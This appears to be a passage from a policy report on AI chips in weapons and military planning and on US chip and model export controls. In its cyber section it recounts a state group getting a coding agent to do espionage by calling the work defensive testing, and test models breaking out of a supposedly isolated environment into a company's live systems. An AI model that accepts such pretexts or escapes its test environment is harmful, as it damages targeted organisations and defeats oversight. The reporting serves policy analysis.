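The best-documented AI chips in weapons are Jetson modules that Ukraine's military intelligence service has found in Russian drones and missiles. According to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*, the service found a Jetson Orin among the mostly Chinese parts of a V2U drone. The drone has a single satellite navigation module and probably finds its way by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain. The service linked this design to Ukrainian jamming, which disrupts satellite navigation. iHLS's *Ukrainian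 Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* reports that the Jetson costs $249 and was inside a Chinese-made mini-PC.

In June 2025 Ukraine's defence intelligence service examined a new version of the Shahed-136 attack drone that Ukrainian forces had shot down in the Sumy region. The drone contained an infrared camera and a Jetson Orin, as Khrystoforov (2025) reported in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*.

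The service announced in August 2026 that it had found a Jetson Orin in a new cruise missile, the S-71. It said only that the module "may indicate" that Russia is putting AI into the missile, as quoted by Levytska (2026) in *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* identifies the module as a 16-gigabyte Orin NX, the same model that ran YOLO11n at 43.7 frames per second. The August announcement also covered Shahed-type drones with a passive radar seeker, which homes in on air defence radar signals.

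All these findings come from one side in the war. The service published photographs, but it has an interest in stricter sanctions, and ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) quotes its call for them. Finding a module shows that Russia could obtain it and chose to install it, but not what software it ran or how often the weapon picked the right target.

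Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that the modules are consumer products for students, developers and start-ups, and that they are not available in Russia. The company closed its Russian offices in 2022, before the Orin NX came out, so the missile's module must have reached Russia by another route. Nvidia has pointed out that many resellers offer used modules.

### Maven in the Iran war

Palantir, an American data analytics company, built the Maven Smart System for the US armed forces. The system runs on servers and combines intelligence from many sources in one program, where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, this reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

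The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon used Maven to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The first day's total averages about one target every 86 seconds.

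Accounts differ on the role of Claude, a language model from Anthropic. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, and Iranian state media reported 182.

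The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Air Force Times cites satellite images, analysed by Amnesty International, that show a wall separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website. News organisations broadly agree that the Americans relied on outdated information about the site. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so these accounts depend largely on unnamed officials.

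Maven's role in the Minab strike remains disputed. Semafor's sources blamed the strike on people using old data, not on AI. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said AI had helped with the targeting but he believed a human had made the final decision. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) overstates the article's own summary, which says the unreleased review lists three causes: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Maven.

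Other reports describe warnings that had no effect. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, wrote that an intelligence analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but that investigators found the note had gone unseen because computer systems were not connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources, who said officials had ignored, out of "expediency", alerts in the Pentagon's target-development software to recheck old intelligence.

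These accounts are compatible, because a database can contain an outdated entry, software can recommend the site on that basis, and a person can approve it without checking. If that happened, asking whether a human or a machine chose the school leaves out the outdated entry and the missing check. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

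Amdahl's law helps explain the pressure to shorten checks. Suppose a strike once took eight hours to prepare and half an hour to check. If software cuts preparation to five minutes, the whole process is nearly 15 times as fast, but checking now takes 86 percent of the time. Commanders who want to go even faster can cut little except the checking. At half an hour each, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or a day for 21 people working around the clock.

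A lack of computing power probably did not prevent a better check. A satellite image of 20,000 by 20,000 pixels can be cut into about 980 tiles of 640 by 640 pixels. Running YOLO11m on all of them takes about 66 trillion operations, or 0.7 seconds on an H100 working at a tenth of its peak speed. One H100 could process an old and a new image for each of the 13,000 targets in about five hours. A vehicle detector cannot recognise a school, and software that looks for new walls or entrances might need more computation, but it would still be a small amount for a data centre. Semafor notes that software can compare satellite images for changes, and that it is unclear whether anyone requested such a comparison.

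The US military has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The same AI chips can therefore help check targets as well as find them.

The speed did not bring a quick victory either. By July, the American commander in the region had reportedly said that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military success.

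### Do these uses justify controls on advanced chips?

Parallel chips are useful on board weapons because they let a drone recognise terrain or vehicles by itself, so it can keep working when jamming cuts its radio link or satellite navigation. The chips needed for this are small and cheap. At $249 each, modules for 10,000 drones would cost about $2.5 million, and a buyer can get them second-hand, a few at a time. Limits on the most powerful data-centre GPUs do little to stop these purchases. The Maven targeting system is a better argument for the military importance of data-centre chips, but public accounts of its use in Iran focus on software, data and staff, and give little evidence that its results depended on the newest chips.

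The networks must first be trained on larger machines, as supporters of controls can point out, but those machines need not be very large. The detectors for the traffic review were trained on four V100s, a GPU from 2017. Ranjan and colleagues took a network that already recognised everyday objects and adapted it to recognise fish in less than an hour on one A100. For YOLO11n, 100 passes through their 2,800 training images would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations, roughly one 700-millionth of the number in DeepSeek-V3's training run. Even if the original training on everyday objects took a thousand times as many operations as the adaptation, the total would still be a tiny fraction of DeepSeek-V3's.

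The reply becomes stronger as on-board models grow. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) ran Qwen2-VL-2B, a two-billion-weight model that answers questions about pictures, on a Raspberry Pi 5. Each answer took 212 joules on the CPU and 64 on a small add-on accelerator, about 280 times as much as YOLO11n used per frame on the Jetson. Such a model is too slow for steering, but it could describe a scene or help choose between objects that a faster detector has found.

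Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²² operations. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, this would take one H800 about a year, or 32 of them 11 days. Controls on advanced chips could make this training harder, and they would matter much more for models a hundred times as large. But Alibaba has published the weights of Qwen2-VL-2B, so a weapons maker can download the finished model without owning any training chips.

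## Computing clusters, general-purpose AI models and their military use

Supporters of export controls argue that advanced AI chips now affect armed forces mainly indirectly, through models that civilian companies train. The argument has four steps:

1. A company with a larger cluster of advanced chips can train and run stronger general-purpose models.
2. Those models can do militarily useful work, such as finding flaws in software, analysing intelligence, planning operations and helping with weapons research.
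3. Armed forces adopt models that companies developed for civilian customers.
4. The supply of chips to a country's civilian companies therefore affects its military power.

The US government has made versions of this argument since 2023. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warns that China and certain other countries could use models trained on advanced chips for military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. An exporter may therefore need a licence even to supply a data centre outside those countries, if it knows that the centre will train such a model for a Chinese company. BIS gave no example of a model used in these ways, so the evidence for each step of the argument has to come from other sources.

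### Whether larger clusters make stronger models

Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's error in predicting text is inversely proportional to roughly the twentieth root of the computation used to train it. With ten times as much computation, the error is about 11 percent lower (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89), and with a hundred times as much it is about 21 percent lower. This relationship is regular but concerns only text prediction, so researchers have to measure separately whether a model can break into a network or plan a supply route.

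*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in which AI models attacked a simulated company network. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model 18 months earlier. Developers used more chips over that period, but they also improved their training methods and data, and the tests do not measure how much each contributed.

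Spending gives indirect evidence that scale matters. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, or by a factor of 32 to about 500 over five years. Companies would probably not keep paying for this if smaller clusters gave the same results. Woodward and Rogoyski also report that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run such models.

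### Attacking and defending software

Cyber operations provide the best evidence that general-purpose models can do military work, because it is usually clear whether an attack succeeded. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had told Anthropic's coding agent that the work was defensive security testing, then used the agent against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, including scanning networks, exploiting weaknesses, collecting passwords and sorting stolen data. Only a few intrusions succeeded, and the model sometimes invented results, so people had to check its work.

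This group used a commercial American service, so it did not need advanced chips of its own. The case supports the claim that strong models are useful to states, but it also shows that a state can use one without training it.

When the NCSC published its results in March 2026, no publicly available model had finished the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. An attempt cost about £65. By July, the strongest American models were completing the attack in six or seven out of ten attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a version of Anthropic's Mythos model also solved a simulation of an industrial control system in three out of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

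Simulated networks are often easier targets than real ones because nobody is watching for intruders. In July 2026, however, several OpenAI models found a previously unknown flaw and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the models with reduced safeguards in what it thought was an isolated environment. In September, OpenAI said that its new Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially get the strongest capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

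An armed force can use such models to steal weapon designs or to disrupt an enemy's communications and supplies. It can also use them to find and repair flaws in its own software, so stronger models do not necessarily favour the attacker. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as missing software updates and default passwords. Defenders can fix these without an advanced model, but many are slow to do so.

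### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography protects military communications, and AI models have begun to find weaknesses in it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes two results from July 2026. One is an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data with a shared key. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge its safety margin. Neither result affected any system in use.

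Outsiders can check some of these discoveries more easily than others. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result only speeds up an attack that remains impractical, so experts have to check the mathematics.

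Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI then announced a more serious discovery in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, each company had found flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are mathematical, so a software update that keeps the same method cannot remove them. The companies have reported the flaws to the US government and are withholding their methods. They wrote that there is no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are not affected. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

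Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American military and intelligence networks, had urged the operators of those networks to speed up the same change. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials saw no immediate threat but researchers expected attacks to improve.

A state that found such a weakness in secret could read other countries' messages until they changed their systems. It could also decrypt messages it had intercepted and stored years earlier. China's armed forces appear interested in doing this. CSET researchers found a Chinese military request for software to test encryption methods, including what was probably a standard the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. The researchers suggest the aim may be to read old intercepted material.

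The results are strong evidence of what advanced models can do. They do not show how large a cluster another country would need to repeat them, because the two companies have not disclosed how much computing power their discoveries took.

### What China's armed forces ask for

The American military uses, in its Maven targeting system, a model built for civilian customers. More documents are available on China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), because it publishes many of its purchase requests to attract commercial suppliers. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 for CSET. They selected the documents using keywords and a language model, translated them with the model, and reviewed a large subset themselves.

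The requests include software to predict social unrest from news and social media, a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and tools to track ships and submarines. Others concern deepfakes, jamming and cyberattacks. Most have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA is trying out many ideas cheaply. The study counts anything that could support AI, including data collection and virtual reality equipment, so not all of the 9,000 requests are for AI models. It covers only unclassified documents, and Probasco and colleagues could not determine whether the projects produced systems that the PLA adopted.

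A separate CSET study found 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 organisations in the same two years. The PLA was already buying from civilian companies in 2020. In CSET's sample of 343 AI-related contracts from that year, most suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010.

Large language models appear more often in recent requests. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, CSET, April 2026) describes requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies. In August 2025 one unit asked for a DeepSeek model to translate, extract information from documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training system, connected to DeepSeek and other models,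 with functions called "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on Nvidia chips, so these requests connect American hardware to Chinese military demand even though the PLA did not buy the chips itself. McFaul and Bresnick believe that companies rather than the government develop China's most capable models. If they are right, the companies' access to chips probably matters more to the PLA than its own purchases do.

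An October 2025 Reuters review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, carried by the Taipei Times, found a similar preference. A dozen PLA tenders from that year indicated the use of DeepSeek models, while only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for a team of planners. Reuters could not verify the claim, and speed alone does not show that the assessments were good.

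There is less evidence about weapons research. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested sixteen H100s to study how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, using models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. This work could help engineers design aircraft that are harder to detect, or sensors that detect them better. But the request shows only what the laboratory planned to do, and no public result shows how much the models contributed.

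### How many chips the PLA has sought

Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 for WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. More than 540 of them name a specific chip model. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives these counts for four Nvidia chips:

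| Chip | Records | Position under US export controls |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | restricted since October 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | version for China, legal for about a year |
| H100 | 58 | restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 17 | version for China, restricted since October 2023 |

The buyers came from every major branch of the PLA. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*, they included units that work on simulating nuclear explosions, war games and cyberattacks. One cyber unit wanted A100 servers that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program that does not involve AI but uses the chips' parallel hardware. Hashcat guesses a password, applies the target system's scrambling function to it, and compares the result with the stored version. No guess depends on another, so a GPU can test thousands at the same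 time.

Some PLA units rent computing power instead of buying chips. McFaul and Bresnick found a July 2024 request for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer whose operator could also provide Nvidia V100s or A100s. The PLA's logistics force awarded a commercial provider in China a contract worth about $2.8 million for GPU time. The chips stay in a civilian data centre and the unit sends its computing jobs there, so customs officers have no military shipment to stop.

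Patents give some idea of which chips military researchers use. Over two years, Reuters found 35 applications from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and seven universities with defence ties that referred to Nvidia's A100, compared with 15 AI-related ones that cited Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters could not tell whether the researchers had obtained their Nvidia chips before the export ban. A patent also does not show that anyone built the invention.

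*Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by the American non-profit research group C4ADS, looked for more recent purchases in contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had obtained at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million. The stated purposes were civilian in the examples it published, such as medical AI and a communications platform, and the links to the armed forces were mostly indirect. Shanghai Maritime University, for instance, had previously supplied an institute owned by a state shipbuilder that makes warships. These findings are stronger evidence that restricted chips still reach China than that the Chinese armed forces use them.

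A tender is only a request for offers, and WireScreen found that some tenders failed because suppliers could not get the chips. One record may cover a single chip or several hundred, so the 540 records cannot be converted into a number of chips. The 56 chips that C4ADS counted equal less than 3 percent of the 2,048 that DeepSeek used to train V3, in a cluster that was itself small by commercial standards.

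The largest contract WireScreen documented, worth about $55 million, was for a cluster of 474 servers at the National University of Defense Technology. Even if each server held eight AI chips, a common number, the cluster would have about 3,800. That might be enough to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, but the biggest companies have clusters of 100,000 chips or more.

### Licences for AI models

In June 2026 the US government briefly restricted AI models themselves. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two most capable models, Mythos and Fable. The order covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not separate foreign users from American ones that quickly,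 so it disabled the models for everyone.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The government based its order partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries such as China and Russia. On 26 June it exempted a group of trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos, and on 30 June it withdrew all the restrictions, after the models had been offline for 18 days.

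The law firm considers the order unprecedented for two reasons. An earlier rule covered a model's weights, which a buyer can copy and run, but not the model itself. The Commerce Department had also advised companies for years that using software over the internet was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers.

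The order shows that officials had begun to worry about what a model can do, regardless of who owns the chips it runs on. Limits on chip exports do not stop a foreign user from reaching an American model over the internet, as the espionage group did in 2025. But the order applied to one company and lasted less than three weeks, and in November BIS turned back to regulating hardware with its rule on remote access to advanced chips. Officials have therefore added control of models to the control of chips without replacing it.

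### Running a model takes few chips

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has argued that China does not need Nvidia's chips to build up its armed forces. A company spokesman told Reuters that China "has more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications". Nvidia has an interest in this view because it earns money from sales to China, but the limited amount of hardware that a model needs supports it.

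Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers* describes three PLA requests for at least eight H20s to run DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights. Eight H20s have 768 gigabytes of memory, and the weights take up 671 gigabytes at eight bits each. That leaves 97 gigabytes, enough for the keys and values of about 1.4 million tokens, or ten long conversations of 131,072 tokens each. A single server could support a small group of analysts, and export controls are unlikely to stop a determined government from getting one.

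The number of chips starts to matter when an armed force wants to run many copies of a model at once. Liu calculates that sixteen H20s running a model of DeepSeek-V3's size can serve 64 users, or four per chip, generating up to about 50 tokens per second for each user. At that ratio, 400 analysts would need about 100 chips, and 100,000 software agents running around the clock would need about 25,000, or more if the agents had to keep long documents in memory.

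How many agents an armed force would want depends on the task. A few hundred may be enough to summarise intelligence reports, because people have to read the summaries. Searching for software flaws could use many more, because an armed force and its suppliers use a huge number of programs, and agents can search each one separately. In a conflict, both sides might search the same programs, and the side with more agents would be more likely to find a given flaw first.

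### Downloading an open model

Companies that publish a model's weights let anyone run it, including armed forces that could not have trained it. In July 2026 Moonshot, a Chinese company, introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which would barely fit in the combined memory of two servers with eight H20 chips each.

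British and American government institutes compared Kimi K3's cyber capabilities with those of leading closed models, whose weights the developers keep to themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski report these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chooses, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
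| Network attacks completed in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The closed models ran without their usual safeguards, which would have made them less helpful to an ordinary customer for an attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting one. An armed force that downloads such a model gets a useful tool, though one clearly weaker than the best closed models of the time.

More chips can make up for part of this difference. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of 10 percent, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

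1 − 0.9*ⁿ*

This reaches 90 percent after 22 attempts. A model that succeeds 65 percent of the time needs only three. At the £65 per attempt that the NCSC reported for its own test, 22 attempts would cost only about £1,400. On a real network, however, failed attempts may alert the defenders, and the NCSC found that models' attacks tend to be noisy. Repeating attempts also doesn't help with tasks the model cannot do at all, and Kimi K3 failed all 41 attempts to gain full control through a software flaw.

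Open models weaken the case for controlling the chips that armed forces buy for themselves. They have less effect on the case for limiting chip sales to Chinese AI companies. These companies train many of the leading open models, so slowing their progress would leave the PLA with weaker Chinese models to download, though it could still use open models from other countries.

### Better algorithms

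Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation. DeepSeek adapted its software and model design to train V3 with slower links between its chips than American companies had. McFaul and Bresnick also mention distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. Chinese companies have reportedly distilled American models, which lets them benefit from computation that someone else paid for.

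Better methods also help companies with large clusters. If a new method halves the computation needed to train a given model, a company with 2,000 chips can train a model that used to require 4,000, and a company with 20,000 can train one that used to require 40,000. If both know the method, the larger company still has ten times as much effective computing power. It can also test more ideas at once, which helps it find the next improvement.

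A shortage of chips therefore delays a capability more than it prevents it. If better methods halved the computation required every year, a company with a tenth of its rival's chips would reach the same level a little over three years later. Three years could matter in a race to find flaws in cryptography, because the first country to succeed could exploit them before others had changed their systems. But a model three years behind the best may be good enough for translating documents or summarising reports.

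Zhu Qichao, a Chinese senior colonel who leads a research centre at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". That is consistent with a delay, though he may have had reasons to play down or exaggerate the effect.

### Data and organisation

An armed force also needs good data, working networks and people who know how to use a model. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* drew on 59 articles about the difficulties of adopting AI, which Chinese officers, engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022. The strike on the school in Minab showed that a well-equipped military can act on outdated information.

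More computing power helps with some of these problems. An armed force with little combat experience can run many simulated battles and test several competing systems at once. But a simulation's reliability depends on its assumptions, and more chips cannot make up for missing data about an enemy.

The PLA sets short deadlines when it buys technology, which lets it discard ideas that do not work. However, many of its requests require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out some of the newest companies. Probasco and colleagues also note that the PLA does not fully trust its officers' judgement and hopes that AI will compensate. Officers who rely on AI for that reason may struggle to notice when its advice is wrong.

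The United States has more computing power and operational experience, but the CSET researchers quoted by The Decoder think slow procurement and disputes with AI companies such as Anthropic are weakening its position. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), Anthropic has been fighting in court to keep the Pentagon from using its models for fully automated killing and mass surveillance of Americans. Having the largest clusters and the strongest models therefore does not guarantee that a country's armed forces can use them as they wish.

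## How export law tells an AI chip from an ordinary processor

Nobody can tell by looking at a chip whether it will be used to train a language model or run a bank's accounting software, so exporters need a rule based on numbers from its data sheet. American officials have changed those numbers several times. The early ones measured how fast a chip could run physics simulations, and by that standard some of today's most powerful AI chips would score lower than a server CPU.

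### Measures made for supercomputers

In the 1990s the US government rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), the unit used in the debate over nuclear simulation. An operation on 64-bit numbers counted in full, one on 32-bit numbers as two-thirds and one on 16-bit numbers as half. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that officials repeatedly had to raise the export limit. In January 2002 President George W. Bush raised it to 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the level below which the 1995 study had described controls as impractical.

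Clusters caused a more basic problem, because a buyer who could not get a licence for one fast computer could buy a hundred slower ones, each below the limit, and connect them with standard network cables. In 1994 NASA researchers linked 16 ordinary PCs into a parallel computer called Beowulf, and many laboratories copied the idea. Gustafson's results had already shown that a simulation can use many processors efficiently if the problem grows with the machine.

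In 2006 BIS replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP). For each processor, the exporter takes the peak rate *R* of 64-bit floating-point operations, in trillions per second, multiplies it by a weight *W*, and adds up the results:

APP = *W*₁ × *R*₁ + *W*₂ × *R*₂ + … + *Wₙ* × *Rₙ*

The export rule multiplies each processor's peak speed by a weight, which is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. A machine with 100 processors that each peak at 0.01 trillion operations per second would score 0.9 if they were vector processors and 0.3 if they were ordinary ones. The limit in 2006 was 0.75, so only the vector machine needed a licence.

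Vector processors get the higher weight because they reached a larger share of their peak speed than ordinary processors did. The vector supercomputers of that time had expensive memory systems that delivered long rows of numbers without interruption, while ordinary processors spent much of a scientific calculation waiting for data. The vector units in current CPUs do not qualify for the higher weight, because the definition requires registers that hold at least 64 numbers each, and an AVX-512 register holds eight 64-bit numbers.

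APP still treats a cluster of separate servers that exchange messages as many small computers, because exporters add processors together only if they share memory through hardware. It also measures AI chips poorly, because it ignores calculations on numbers shorter than 64 bits. An H100 scores about 20, a 96-core AMD processor about 2.3, and Nvidia's B300, which has hardly any FP64 units, about 0.4.

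### The 2022 test and the chips designed around it

In October 2022 BIS created a class of controlled goods, 3A090, for advanced computing chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues summarise it as covering chips with both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a combined input and output bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth condition was meant to single out chips that can work together in large clusters.

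Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions. The rule covered only chips that met both, so Nvidia could avoid it by changing one. It sold China the A800 and later the H800, which had essentially the same processors as the A100 and H100 but with links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia also cut the H800's FP64 speed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s despite the slower links.

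The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that such chips gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted by CSET. In October 2023, BIS replaced the bandwidth condition with a measure of a chip's performance per square millimetre (BIS, 2023).

### How to calculate a chip's score

The score is called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. Each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so TPP is trillions of operations per second times the number of bits. The exporter calculates TPP for every number format the chip supports, without sparsity, and uses the highest result. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits, and both give a TPP of 4,992. Multiplying by the bit length therefore prevents a chip from scoring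 higher just because it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to CSET, the area includes caches but not the separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory or silicon made with older, flat transistors. If a package contains several pieces of silicon, their scores count together, so a designer cannot avoid the rule by splitting a large chip into smaller ones in the same package.

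The 2023 rule uses these two numbers and asks whether the company designed or marketed the chip for data centres:

| Requirement for export to China | Data-centre chips | Other chips |
|---|---|---|
| Full licence | TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92 | never |
| Expedited procedure | TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 to 5.92 | TPP of 4,800 or more |
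| None under this rule | everything below | TPP below 4,800 |

An exporter using the expedited procedure applies at least 25 days before shipping. Under the rule, officials were to refuse most applications for a full licence to export to China.

The next table applies the thresholds to seven processors. Nvidia quotes 100 trillion eight-bit operations per second for the Jetson Orin NX, the module that Ukraine reported finding in a Russian cruise missile. That figure assumes sparsity, so the calculation uses 50 trillion.

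| Processor | Trillion operations per second × bits | TPP | Density | Result under the 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 990 × 16 | 15,840 | 19.5 | full licence |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 6.0 | full licence |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (gaming) | 661 × 8 | 5,285 | 8.7 | expedited |
| Intel Xeon 6978P (CPU) | 258 × 16 | 4,130 | about 1.8 | expedited |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 2.9 | none |
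| AMD 9995WX (CPU) | 15.4 × 32 | 490 | – | none |
| Jetson Orin NX | 50 × 8 | 400 | – | none |

The gaming card has a higher score than the A100 but faces looser export rules because Nvidia sells it for desktop computers. Nvidia's L40S, a data-centre card with the same processor design as the gaming card, needs a full licence.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the export thresholds. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 points under 2,400, and its density is below 3.2. Without the density condition, Nvidia could have reached the same TPP with a small, cheap chip about one-seventh the size of an H200's processor, and sold seven of them for every H200. But such a chip would have the H200's density of 19.5 and need a full licence. Nvidia instead used a full-sized piece of silicon with most of its arithmetic capacity missing, which made the H20 expensive because each one takes up as much of a factory's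 output as an H200. Below a TPP of 1,600 there is no density condition, so small, efficient chips can still be exported freely, but it takes ten of them to match one H200.

The Jetson falls so far below every threshold that the rule doesn't restrict the chips used in weapons like the Russian missile, though separate sanctions cover sales to Russia. That could change as embedded chips improve. Nvidia's Jetson T5000, made for robots, does about 1,035 trillion FP4 operations per second without sparsity, which gives it a TPP of 4,140. A chip with a TPP 16 percent higher would fall into the expedited class.

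### CPUs that cross the line

BIS probably didn't mean to control the Intel processor in the table, which is a CPU. CSET points out that the agency's list of chip types for the 2022 and 2023 rules left out general-purpose processors, although BIS included them in a weaker anti-terrorism control it updated at the same time. But the thresholds apply to any chip that reaches them.

CSET examined more than 900 AI chip products, including CPUs with AI features. It found 13 of Intel's Xeon data-centre CPUs that appeared to need the expedited procedure, and four processors that might need a full licence: three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy, and Tesla's D1. Whether the D1 counts as a CPU is debatable, because Tesla designed it to train neural networks for its cars.

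Makers of CPUs rarely publish the figures needed for TPP, so CSET calculated operations per second by multiplying operations per core per cycle, the number of cores, and cycles per second. For the Xeon 6978P at its base clock rate, this gives the 258 trillion operations per second in the table. But CPUs can run faster than their base rate when cooling allows. At 2.44 gigahertz on all cores, the same chip would reach a TPP of 4,800 and need a full licence. CSET used the faster "all core boost" rate where Intel gave one, and noted that BIS had not said which rate to use.

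Nearly all of that score comes from the matrix units. With only its vector units, the Xeon would do about 16 trillion 32-bit operations per second and have a TPP of about 520. The matrix units take up roughly an eighth of the chip in Intel's AMX processors, so whether a CPU counts as an advanced AI chip depends on a small part of its area. Companies can also disable these units, and CSET expects designers to sell China versions without them. It cites a precedent in which Intel disabled a vector extension on a 2021 processor, first through low-level software and later physically.

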